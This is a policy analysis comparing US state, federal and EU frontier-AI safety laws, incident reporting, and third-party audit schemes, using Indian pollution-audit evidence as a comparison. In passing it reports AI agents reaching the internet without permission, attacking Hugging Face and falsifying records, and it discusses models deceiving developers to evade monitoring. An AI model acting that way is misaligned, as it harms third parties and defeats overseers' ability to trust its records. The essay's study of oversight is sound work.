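In California and New York, companies may redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. Neither law requires them to send the unredacted text to the state. The original RAISE Act would have let New York's attorney general see an unredacted safety protocol, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes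 AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

The FRONTIER Act would give the government more information, because the Under Secretary would receive an unredacted copy of every document, but the public would get less, because companies could also withhold details of their "risk-prevention mechanisms." Those details could include most of what an outside expert would need to judge whether the safeguards work.

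A transparency report is due only on release, so developers don't have to publish one for a prototype that stays inside the company. But SB 53 does require large developers to send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from internal use. These summaries are confidential. Late amendments removed the assessments from the public disclosure requirements, according to a California Legislature bill analysis. The summaries are due every three months unless the company sets another reasonable schedule and informs the state. In New York and under the FRONTIER Act, the authorities would have to agree to a different schedule.

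### Reporting incidents

Under the American texts, developers ordinarily have either 72 hours or 15 days to report a critical safety incident. They report to the state's emergency agency in California and Illinois, and to the financial regulator in New York.

| Law | Who receives incident reports | Deadline | Redaction of published documents | Internal use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery | Allowed; company keeps the full text for five years | Covered; confidential summaries |
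| RAISE Act | New office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | Same as California | Covered; confidential summaries |
| SB 315 | State emergency agency and attorney general | 72 hours | Allowed; company keeps the full text for five years | Covered; summaries to the emergency agency |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | The Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the Code | Allowed in public summaries; AI Office sees the full framework | Partly covered |
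| FRONTIER Act | Under Secretary, and state attorneys general who opt in | 72 hours | Allowed; Under Secretary receives the full text | Covered; confidential summaries |

The Illinois deadline starts when the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Illinois Senate GOP's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026) describes the internal-use summaries. All four American texts also require a developer to alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury.

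The definition of an incident matters more than the deadline. SB 53 has four categories:

1. Someone gains access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
3. The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke such deception do not count.

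The first category would not require a company to tell California if thieves copied a leading model's weights until someone was hurt as a result. By then, a report would do little to prevent harm. The RAISE Act has the same condition.

The attack on Hugging Face hurt nobody physically and caused nothing like $1 billion in damage, which rules out the first three categories. The fourth is more debatable. OpenAI's agents falsified some records during a test of hacking rather than one designed to provoke deception. But the falsification was small in scale, and it's unclear whether it showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

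Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that California decided the attack did not meet the reporting threshold. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told the same outlet that Governor Gavin Newsom should have accepted his earlier, broader bill, SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024.

OpenAI opposed SB 1047 and did not support SB 53 until after Newsom signed it. In August 2026 it asked California to strengthen SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. It proposed requiring developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise that party's confidential information.

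The proposal would cover another attack like the one on Hugging Face, but it may not cover agents that disrupt the developer's own systems, as OpenAI's did on 4 July, or people stealing model weights. It came in the last days of the legislative session, and in November researchers were still asking California to ensure that the government received enough information about serious incidents.

The FRONTIER Act drops the condition about death or injury, so any theft of weights or loss of control would count, but it doesn't define loss of control. If the term includes an agent reaching the internet without permission, OpenAI's 72 hours would have started in late May, when an internal team noticed this happening. If it means a successful break-in at another company, the 72 hours would have started around 20 July, when OpenAI found the Hugging Face credentials. The attack took place between those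 two dates, which are eight weeks apart. The developer would initially decide which reading was right.

A member of the public can also report an incident to California's Office of Emergency Services, and the FRONTIER Act would create a similar channel. Hugging Face could have used such a channel, but a victim may not know whose model attacked it.

### The EU Code of Practice

The EU AI Act requires the provider of a model with systemic risk to evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. The Act states these duties in general terms. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025, describes them in more detail.

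Signing the Code is voluntary, but companies must comply with the Act either way. Signatories can use the Code to demonstrate compliance, while other companies must do so by other means. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed in 2025. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

That chapter is the part that resembles SB 53. A signatory writes a safety framework and, for each model, a report arguing that the risks are acceptable. It sends both to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The AI Office therefore sees the company's full argument, while California's government mostly sees the same summary as the public. European citizens may see less than Californians, since signatories have to publish summaries only if doing so is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

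The Code's deadlines for a first incident report depend on the harm. A company has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. The five-day deadline applies to the theft of model weights even if nobody is hurt.

A break-in like the one at Hugging Face would seem to belong there too, unless it falls under the Act's exemption for research, testing and development done before a model reaches the market. The exemption probably covers OpenAI's prototype, but the company might have had to report the part played by GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale. The Commission could not enforce these duties until 2 August 2026, three weeks after the attack.

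### The first year of SB 53

The public can see only some of the disclosures made under SB 53. Frameworks and model reports are on the companies' websites. Summaries on internal use and incident reports go to the Office of Emergency Services, and both are exempt from California's public records law. There is no public count of either for 2026. Starting 1 January 2027, the office must produce a yearly report on incidents, with the details anonymized and combined. If only two or three companies have reported anything, the first report may have to be very brief to avoid identifying them.

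The best-known alleged breach concerns GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released in February 2026 and, as a precaution, treated as highly capable in cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed that OpenAI released it without extra measures that its own framework required. Fortune reported that the dispute was about whether the model was autonomous enough for those measures to apply. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI could not prove the model wasn't autonomous enough, because an earlier and weaker OpenAI model had already led benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. It added that if the rules were unclear, OpenAI should have clarified them before the release.

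The attorney general's office told Fortune that it was "committed to enforcing the laws of our state". No finding against OpenAI has become public. The case shows why it is hard to hold a company to its own rules when they are ambiguous, since the company wrote them and holds most of the evidence about what its model can do. But the Midas Project could make its allegation only because OpenAI had published its framework and released the model, which let outsiders compare the two.

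In California's lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack, Attorney General Rob Bonta is seeking penalties of $2,500 per violation. That amount matches the state's general law on unfair competition, while SB 53 allows up to $1 million, so the case doesn't appear to be the first big test of SB 53.

### Whether disclosure is enough

Suppose that Northmoor has grown into a large developer. It publishes a framework promising to screen users' requests for help with biological weapons once a model reaches a certain threshold. When a model reaches it, Northmoor turns on the screening and accurately reports doing so, but the screening is easy to get around. Northmoor has complied with SB 53 at every step, and readers of its reports could learn that the safeguard existed but not whether it worked.

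Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, described the law to Fortune as little more than a requirement that companies adopt a safety plan of their choice and be honest about it. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that the law has no systematic way of checking whether companies keep their commitments, and that enforcement will depend on press reports, tips from employees and the attorney general's suspicions. An earlier draft would have partly met this objection with yearly outside audits from 2030, according to a California State Assembly analysis, but the final law leaves them out.

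Defenders of SB 53 mostly accept that it is a first step. Brookings' *What Is California's AI Safety Law* presents it as a way to start with structured transparency and collect evidence for later rules without halting the development of a valuable technology. The approach comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which called it "trust but verify". Newsom convened the working group that wrote the report after he vetoed SB 1047.

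Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, give the fullest defence. They write that legislators risk entrenching bad rules if they act early and leaving people exposed to serious harm if they wait. Requiring companies to disclose what they know should help legislators write a better law next time, and letting companies design their own safeguards uses expertise that the state lacks. Several of the report's contributors have since taken jobs at companies or agencies that the law affects, including Anthropic, OpenAI and the Office of Emergency Services. The contributors are well informed, but some now have an interest in how California applies the law.

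The argument for gathering evidence first is reasonable, especially as nobody yet knows how to write a detailed technical standard for controlling AI agents. But it depends on the evidence reaching the people who write the rules. In the law's first year, the law did not require developers to report the most informative incident, and legislators learned about it from Hugging Face and OpenAI. A wider definition of an incident would close much of this gap in reporting.

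It would not help with the weak screening at Northmoor, because that company had no incident to report and may not have known that its safeguard was weak. Ziosi and colleagues acknowledge the problem, writing that California needs to strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem", meaning the people and organizations able to test what companies claim. Illinois will require outside audits from 2028, but Northmoor would pass because the auditors will check whether a developer has followed its framework.

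## Private verification under government licence

To discover that Northmoor's screening was weak, someone would have to judge whether its framework and safeguards were good enough. The FRONTIER Act and several earlier proposals give that task to private organizations licensed by the government, although government inspectors could also do it.

### Regulatory markets

The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, set out the idea in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). They proposed that government should decide what outcomes it wants and license several private regulators, which would compete over how to achieve them. Each company would have to choose a regulator but could switch based on cost and efficiency. The private regulators could write rules, monitor companies and punish violations, as public agencies do. Hadfield and Clark also expected these regulators to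 develop new methods, some using AI.

Government agencies may lack the staff and speed for this work. Brundage and colleagues also favour private auditing because it would prevent power over AI from becoming too concentrated, since governments already control regulation, law enforcement and national security policy.

The weakness of this model is competition between regulators, because a company that can switch regulators may pick the least demanding one. The government could revoke a lax regulator's licence, but it would first have to notice the problem.

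*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that a government commission license private bodies, which would publish safety and security standards. Developers could opt in, and the body they chose would audit them once a year. In return, victims couldn't sue a certified developer when its customers misused its models, unless the developer was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. The protection wouldn't cover harm from the developer's own use of a model, so Hugging Face could still have sued OpenAI.

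If the commission found that a private body had been negligent, it could revoke the body's licence, and every developer certified by that body would lose its legal protection. A careful company would therefore have a reason to avoid a lenient body, because a rival's accident could lead to both companies losing their protection.

Ball admits that this is "a blunt instrument" and wants the commission to use it only for serious misconduct. But there are only a handful of frontier developers, so revoking one regulator's licence could expose half the industry to lawsuits, including companies that had done nothing wrong. The commission might well hesitate to do that, and a slightly lax regulator would then have less to fear.

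Ball also gives government a smaller role than Hadfield and Clark do. His commission would mainly check that applicants were technically capable and would have no broad power to make rules. The private bodies would decide what counted as good practice, although legislators could later set targets, such as a maximum number of incidents.

Much of the published case for this model comes from a small group of connected people and organizations. Ball was a fellow at Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes the model, and co-wrote *Frontier AI Auditing*. Fathom says in *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* that it takes no corporate donations, so it has no obvious financial stake, but it is an advocate for a model that nobody has yet tried on frontier AI.

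### Two different checks in the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act is closer to Hadfield and Clark's version than to Ball's, because it would require the largest developers to take part. The text before the U.S. House of Representatives contains two separate checks, and a very large developer would need both.

| | Compliance audit | Adequacy assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Who needs it | Large and very large developers | Very large developers only |
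| Question | Has the developer followed its own framework? | Do the framework and safeguards keep catastrophic risk acceptable? |
| Who does it | A competent third party, without a licence | A licensed independent verification organization (IVO) |
| How often | Every year | Continuously, with a report at least every six months |
| Who gets the report first | The developer | The developer and the Under Secretary, at the same time |

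Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, supports the bill. He compares the compliance audit to a professor glancing at an essay to see whether the student answered the question, and the adequacy assessment to judging the essay's argument. This understates the audit's scope a little, because the auditor would also have to assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff responsible for the framework had real authority. Such an audit at OpenAI might have examined who could stop a risky test.

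The bill is inconsistent about how much of the compliance audit the government would see. One clause gives officials a redacted copy, while another requires developers to send the Under Secretary an unredacted copy of anything they publish with redactions. Congress would need to settle this, because officials would learn little more from a redacted audit than the public would.

### From licence to revocation

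The Under Secretary would have 180 days after the bill became law to write the licensing rules. An organization applying to become an IVO would have to submit a plan describing its tests and measurements, how it would keep them up to date, how it would prescribe and check repairs, and the qualifications of its staff and subcontractors.

Before granting a licence, the Under Secretary would have to find that the applicant was independent of the AI industry and that every element of the plan was adequate "to ensure" that the models the IVO assesses meet the bill's risk standard. The second finding is much harder to make and, taken literally, may be impossible for anyone at present. Anthropic, which has studied the question for years, can no longer tell from quick biology tests whether its own models are dangerous.

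The Under Secretary would probably have to read the requirement loosely, because very large developers would not need an IVO until a year after the first IVO with room for a client received its licence. If no applicant qualified, the adequacy assessments would never begin.

Once hired, an IVO could demand unredacted records, interviews with staff and access to systems, including models the developer used only internally. A developer that refused would risk a penalty of up to $1 million a day. Developers could impose narrow security rules to protect trade secrets and confidential business information, but the IVO would have to describe any serious limits these rules created in its report. Transluce, by contrast, must ask OpenAI for more access, and if OpenAI refuses, it can only publish the refusal.

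The IVO would decide how often to report, within the six-month limit. The report would go to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time, so the developer could not soften it before the government read it. Within 30 days the developer would have to publish a summary and a redacted copy. If officials thought the developer had blacked out too much, they could ask the Under Secretary to review the redactions.

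Each report would list any weaknesses and recommend repairs. The developer would then have 14 days to tell the IVO what it had done or intended to do, and the IVO would have seven days to give a signed opinion on whether that was enough. By day 30 the developer would have to send that opinion to the Under Secretary, along with a summary of the findings.

It isn't clear that the developer would have to carry out the repairs. The bill's penalties cover failing to hire an IVO, refusing it access, missing a reporting duty and misleading officials, but not rejecting a recommendation. The Under Secretary may be able to close this gap, since the licensing rules must address "circumstances mandating corrective action". Congress could close it more reliably by adding one sentence to the bill.

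If an IVO concluded between regular reports that an earlier favourable finding no longer held, it would have seven days to file a supplemental report. The Under Secretary could also order an extra assessment at any time, for example after an incident or to check another IVO's work.

The Hugging Face attack shows how fast this process would have to run. Suppose an IVO working at OpenAI had learned of the alert on 27 June 2026 and filed a supplemental report the same day. OpenAI's reply would have been due on 4 July, and the IVO's opinion of that reply on 11 July, the day the attack began. The Under Secretary would have had the IVO's report from the start, but might not have received OpenAI's formal response until 18 July, five days after the attack ended.

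An IVO could still have helped. Its staff would have had a legal right to see the alert and question the people on call, and OpenAI's managers might have stopped the test if they had known a report was going to Washington. But the IVO would first have had to learn of the alert, and the bill does not require developers to send IVOs such alerts automatically.

Under the bill, an IVO that determined that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer the matter within 72 hours to the Secretary of Commerce, who could consider an emergency order. It could choose whether to report lesser violations to the US attorney general and to participating state attorneys general. The alert on 27 June would probably not have triggered the 72-hour duty, because it gave little reason to expect 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

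The Under Secretary would have to revoke the licence of an IVO that had submitted a misleading plan, seriously departed from its plan, lost its independence, neglected its duties or let its methods become obsolete. An IVO would also lose its licence if a model it had verified failed the risk standard, unless the IVO showed that it had identified the problem and recommended adequate repairs that the developer had not made.

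That exception gives IVOs a good reason to report what they find. It may also encourage them to report too much, because a long list of recommendations protects the licence even if it makes the important ones harder to find. Revocation is the main threat to a careless IVO, since the bill would let victims of a catastrophe sue a licensed IVO only over death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct.

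If there were only two or three IVOs, revoking one's licence would leave its clients needing a new assessor at short notice, and the Under Secretary might tolerate poor work to avoid a shortage. The bill partly addresses these risks by requiring a yearly report to Congress on the number, capacity and independence of IVOs.

### Do the benefits outweigh the risk?

An IVO would have to judge whether a developer's precautions ensured that a model's anticipated benefits "outweigh its level of catastrophic risk", considering the probability and size of both. Because such catastrophes have never happened, this cost-benefit analysis would depend heavily on the assessor's judgement.

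Suppose Northmoor has become a very large developer, and its new model will bring benefits worth $10 billion over a year. The worst plausible accident is that someone uses the model to start an epidemic, at a cost of $1 trillion, including a money value for the lives lost. One assessor puts the chance at 1 in 1,000, so the expected loss is $1 billion and the model passes easily. A second assessor, who has read the same test results, puts the chance at 1 in 50, so the expected loss is $20 billion and the model fails.

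Even if both assessors are honest and competent, they have no record of earlier AI-assisted epidemics to check their estimates against. Laboratory tests can show that a model gives useful answers, but not how many people would try to use them or how many would succeed.

The assessors would also have to agree on how much the epidemic would cost. If both put its probability at 1 in 200, an assessor who expected it to cost $1 trillion would calculate an expected loss of $5 billion and pass the model, while one who expected it to cost $3 trillion would calculate a loss of $15 billion and fail it.

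Assessors could also disagree about the benefits. If a rival already sells a model that is almost as good, Northmoor's model might gain its customers only $500 million more than they would have gained without it. An assessor who counted only that extra gain would fail the model even at a risk of 1 in 1,000. The bill doesn't specify which figure to use.

The standard has some odd results even when everyone agrees on the numbers. An incident that causes $2 billion in damage is catastrophic under the bill, yet a model that was certain to cause one would pass if its benefits came to $10 billion, even if the people harmed received none of them. Once the benefits exceeded the risk, the standard would not require Northmoor to pay for another safeguard, even one that cost $10 million and halved the risk.

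I think some weighing of benefits is unavoidable, since a demand for zero risk would rule out every capable model. King is also right that writing today's technical tests into a statute would be a mistake, because the tests would soon be out of date. But Congress could give more guidance without listing tests. It could require developers to adopt any safeguard whose cost is small compared with the risk it removes, or cap the probability of the worst outcomes, whatever the benefits.

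The Under Secretary could also narrow the disagreement. The bill requires minimum rules for assessments, and these could set common assumptions about the cost of an epidemic or how to count benefits, but not about the probability. As the bill stands, each developer would choose its own IVO, so Northmoor could hire the first assessor. Verdicts could then drift in the companies' favour even if everyone acted honestly.

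### What the states have enacted

California, Illinois and Congress use similar terms for quite different schemes. California's SB 813, which Governor Newsom signed on 9 September 2026, creates independent verification organisations (IVOs) but doesn't require anyone to hire them.

The bill began much closer to Ball's proposal. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Multistakeholder regulatory organizations* (2025), the March 2025 draft gave developers immunity from civil lawsuits over harm caused by an AI model if a private body chosen by the attorney general had certified the model. The California Senate Rules Committee's *California AI Standards and Safety Commission* (2026) names Fathom as the source of the bill and describes a January 2026 draft that would have set up a new state commission. A later analysis by the California State Assembly describes two sets of standards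 for that commission to write, one for legal compliance and one for safety well beyond what the law requires.

The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), omits the immunity, the commission and the two sets of standards. It gives the Government Operations Agency, an existing department, until 1 January 2028 to decide how auditors can apply to become IVOs, what expertise and independence they need, and when they should lose their status. The agency must consult working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. IVOs must report to the agency and the legislature each year on their methods and on changes in their funding.

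A developer that hires an IVO gets only modest legal help. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, the company's audit to a recognized standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case, so a court can treat the audit as evidence of care and still find the company liable. The law doesn't give IVOs a right to enter a company's premises or see its records, so their access will depend on their contract with each client.

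The office of Senator McNerney, the bill's author, calls SB 813 a "landmark law" that establishes independent evaluations, but also describes the framework as voluntary. "Landmark" seems generous, because although the law will help buyers tell qualified auditors from unqualified ones, a developer that prefers not to have an audit can ignore it.

A companion law, AB 1405, regulates a wider group of auditors. The same agency must open a public register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029, and from that date only registered auditors may sell or carry out the audits the law covers (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). They may not negotiate for a job with a company while auditing it, or audit a company if their relationship with it would reasonably be expected to impair their judgment. An earlier draft would also have barred auditors from taking a job with the company for 12 months after the audit.

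Members of the public will be able to report misconduct by an auditor, and the agency can investigate, remove the auditor from the register and refer the case to the attorney general. Like SB 813, the law deals with the quality of auditors, but neither restores the audit requirement that California's legislators removed from SB 53.

Illinois is the only state that requires outside audits of frontier developers. Under SB 315, each large developer must hire an independent auditor every year from 1 January 2028. According to Skadden, the requirement starts 90 days after a company first qualifies as large if that date is later. Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* explains that the auditor must have proven expertise in the safety of frontier models and no financial conflicts. The company must publish a summary and a redacted report within 30 days and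 send both to the state emergency agency and the attorney general.

Law firms describe the scope of the Illinois audit differently. DLA Piper (2026) quotes the statute as requiring "an independent audit of compliance". Morrison Foerster says the auditor checks compliance with the Act's requirements for frameworks, while Greenberg Traurig refers to substantial compliance with the Act as a whole. The broader reading would let auditors look at late incident reports and misleading statements as well as breaches of the framework. Neither reading requires auditors to judge whether the safeguards are strong enough.

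### What a deep audit needs

A legal duty to have an audit is little indication of how thorough the audit will be. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate how much confidence readers should place in an auditor's conclusions. The costs below are their estimates, which they describe as very uncertain.

| Level | Time and cost | Access | What it can detect | What it can't rule out |
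|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Queries to several versions of a model, with filters on or off; its written reasoning; some documents and interviews | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps in safeguards | Abilities that only expert prompting brings out; any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Several months; about $1 million or more | Some access to the inside of key models; samples of logs; computing records; interviews across the company | Negligence; selective use of test results; gaps between policy and practice | Problems outside the samples; hidden training runs; skilled fraud |
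| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Full access to all models; any process, decision or relevant employee; continuous monitoring | Most concealment; undisclosed major training runs | Tampering with the monitoring itself; collusion; compromised chips |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident records; hardware checks; surprise inspections; several independent teams | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion |

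The biggest step is from AAL-1, where auditors mostly take the company's word for how it works, to AAL-2. AAL-2 auditors repeat some of the company's tests to see whether it ran them as described, check that the model they are studying is the one customers use, and compare written policies with records of real decisions. For Northmoor, an AAL-2 auditor would switch the screening on and off and spend weeks trying to get around it.

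The paper recommends AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. In January 2026, it estimated that AAL-2 would be feasible by mid-2026. AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but only with large investments. The paper suggests using AAL-4 to verify agreements between the United States and China.

Brundage and colleagues also warn that an accurate audit of one system can give a false picture of the company. An auditor might test a well-behaved public product but not a riskier internal model, or approve a model just before the company connects it to new tools. A company may also protect the service its customers use but leave its model weights easy to steal.

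An audit of GPT-5.6 Sol as customers used it could have been favourable and accurate but still missed the conditions that led to the Hugging Face attack. Auditors therefore need to examine all of a company's models, its computing hardware and how its managers make decisions.

Neither the FRONTIER Act nor the published summaries of SB 315 tie an audit to a level like these. Two companies could each publish a finding of "substantial compliance" even if one auditor spent three weeks reading documents and the other spent six months repeating tests. The FRONTIER Act would at least require auditors to describe their methods, but a required minimum level would be more useful because readers could then compare audits.

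The IVO provisions would give assessors a legal right to something close to AAL-3 access, but not the tools to make full use of it. To rule out hidden training runs, for instance, an auditor has to account for a company's use of computing power, which Brundage and colleagues describe as technically challenging. For the first few years, IVOs would probably reach only AAL-2 conclusions despite their AAL-3 powers.

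### Early pilots

Some trials took place before any law required them. Brundage and colleagues count METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report among the first AAL-1 audits. They also mention an outside review of OpenAI's safety work for its open-weight model gpt-oss. In another trial, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute tested OpenMined's software, which lets an evaluator examine a model without either side exposing its secrets. So far this has worked only on small systems that no customer uses.

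METR and Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face attack after it happened, but their inquiry is better evidence of what deep access can reveal. Reading the agents' raw reasoning led the investigators to disagree with OpenAI about what the agents were trying to do.

Their discovery that agents had falsified records also complicates the assurance levels. Brundage and colleagues designed the higher levels mainly to catch a company that deceives its auditors, but in this case the company might not have known about the falsification. An auditor who samples logs at AAL-2 would need a way to check that the models had not altered them.

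METR's later arrangement with Anthropic goes further than these pilots. I would still place it below AAL-3, because Anthropic withholds some information, such as details of model architecture, whereas AAL-3 auditors could examine any area of concern.

Money is unlikely to be the main obstacle to deeper audits. A company in the FRONTIER Act's top tier will have spent at least $10 billion on AI in three years, or more than $3 billion a year on average. An audit costing $5 million a year would add less than 0.2% to that spending.

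Qualified people will be harder to find. King expects former engineers from the leading AI companies to help found IVOs, along with insurance veterans and experts from government safety institutes. Many of the engineers may own shares in their old employers, but the bill requires independence from the industry. Ball suggests making such staff sell their shares, keeping recent industry employees off the boards of private regulators, and capping the proportion of staff who come from the industry. Each rule would make the auditors more independent but leave fewer people able to do the work.

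## Can auditors paid by developers be independent?

Under the FRONTIER Act, a very large developer would choose its own IVO, so it could pick a lenient one. It would also pay the IVO, giving the IVO a reason to report fewer problems to keep its client. If Northmoor interviewed three IVOs and hired the one that seemed least worried about the company's screening, the other two would learn that leniency wins contracts.

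The temptation grows when a good audit result also helps a company in court. A bill in Ohio would have courts presume that a developer took reasonable care if a licensed IVO had verified it, unless the other side proved otherwise. Connecticut has already passed a law that lets the state approve up to five IVOs in a pilot, and their certification will give companies some legal help.

### The argument over licensing

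In *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, Weil (2026) argues that competition between IVOs would lower standards, as it did among credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Weil, a law professor and fellow at the Institute for Law & AI, doubts that licensing would solve the problem. To catch a lenient IVO, officials would need enough expertise to second-guess its technical judgments and enough independence to resist powerful companies. If the government had such officials, he writes, it would have much less reason to use private verifiers.

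Supporters of private verification often point to Underwriters Laboratories, which manufacturers pay to test their electrical products. Weil replies that a dangerous toaster usually harms the people who buy it, so manufacturers want a safety mark that customers can trust. But much of the danger from frontier AI falls on outsiders such as Hugging Face, whose safety matters less to a developer's customers. Weil would prefer insurers to do the checking, because they lose money when they underestimate a risk.

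Supporters of licensing had given their own answer before Weil's essay appeared. Hadfield and Freedman, in *What Markets Can and Can’t Do for AI Governance*, stress that the IVOs would design and run the tests themselves and would have to show the government that their methods were independent before getting a licence. Fathom (2026), the nonprofit that Freedman heads, adds that the government could revoke the licence of a verifier whose work "does not hold up in the field".

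Weil's objection to licensing is slightly overstated, because checking a sample of an IVO's work takes fewer experts than doing all of it. But Fathom's answer is also incomplete. Flaws in an IVO's work on catastrophic risk might become visible only after a catastrophe, and a lenient IVO could go many years without one. In the meantime, the threat of losing its licence would do little to discourage leniency unless someone rechecked its findings.

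### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence comes from pollution audits in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996 the state has required many of its most polluting plants to get a yearly environmental audit, and each plant used to choose and pay its own auditor. Gujarat already had several of the safeguards that supporters of licensing recommend. Audit teams needed technical qualifications and had to renew their certification every two years. A firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and an auditor that filed false reports could lose its certification.

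Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state's pollution regulator to test a different system. They studied all 473 eligible plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. They chose 233 plants at random for the new system and left the other 240 under the old one. For two years, the 233 plants had different rules:

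1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees (about $900), enough to cover a proper audit and a small profit.
3. Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings on unannounced visits, typically ten days after the audit.
4. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the colleges' readings. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

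Under the old system, plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant in the study, cost roughly 40,000. Some auditors probably did not take all the measurements they reported.

Repeat readings at plants under the old system showed that the auditors' reports were unreliable. For suspended particles, a harmful air pollutant, auditors reported 7% of readings as above the legal limit, while the colleges found 59% above it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, where they would attract little attention, compared with only 19% of the colleges' readings. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as legal.

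The new system cut these false reports by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more pollution at the plants where the new rules applied, which rules out the possibility that the scheme had simply attracted more honest firms. Some false reporting continued. Auditors under the new system still placed 39% of their particle readings just below the limit, compared with 14% of the colleges' readings at the same group of plants.

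About six months after the last audits, plants under the new system also polluted less than the others, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how much readings vary). Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and it came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed.

Duflo and colleagues attribute this pattern to the regulator's penalties. When inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, the regulator threatened closure or cut off the plant's power in over 70% of cases. Plants less than 50% above the limit faced such penalties in under 10% of cases. Plants that faced little risk of a severe penalty had little reason to clean up, even when auditors reported their pollution accurately.

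Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a policy group, similarly says that outside AI testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools", according to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026). An honest IVO might achieve less than Gujarat's auditors did, because the FRONTIER Act does not clearly require developers to make the fixes an IVO recommends.

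The experiment has limits. Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes as a package, so they can't say how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy pay began, which suggests the pay mattered, but the researchers did not test it separately by random assignment. They also warn that the colleges might eventually have colluded with the auditors. Around 30% of plants filed no audit report in a given year under either system, although the state could close them for it.

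The costs seem reasonable. Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the new system cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits worth $7,300, mostly from cleaner air and water.

Gujarat's regulator changed its rules in 2015. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* reports that the new guidelines require random assignment, and EPIC India says they also require someone to double-check the auditors' work. According to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India*, auditors now receive a predetermined fee. All three organizations have ties to the study or its researchers. The regulator evidently found the system practical, but its decision doesn't show whether auditors stayed honest after the experiment ended.

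### Accounting, credit ratings and Boeing

Before 2002, American accounting firms mostly reviewed each other's work and could sell consulting to the companies they audited. In 2000, Arthur Andersen earned more from the energy company Enron for consulting and other services than for auditing. Enron, which had used its accounts to hide large debts, collapsed in 2001.

Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. The Board decides which firms may audit listed companies, inspects their work and can fine them. The Act also barred audit firms from most consulting for the companies they audit and required them to replace the partner in charge of each audit every five years. A committee of independent directors, rather than the managers whose accounts are under review, now chooses the auditor.

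The company still pays, and it can keep the same audit firm indefinitely. Three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had testified in favour of making companies change firms, as Duflo and colleagues recount, but Congress did not adopt the idea. The Board's inspectors still find serious faults in many audits, but they deliberately pick riskier ones, so their results don't show how good audits are in general. It is also difficult to say how many frauds the Act has prevented.

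Credit-rating agencies, which judge how likely a borrower is to repay, had a similar conflict of interest. Before 2008, banks that turned mortgages into securities chose and paid the agencies that rated those securities. The agencies gave their highest ratings to many securities that later lost much of their value.

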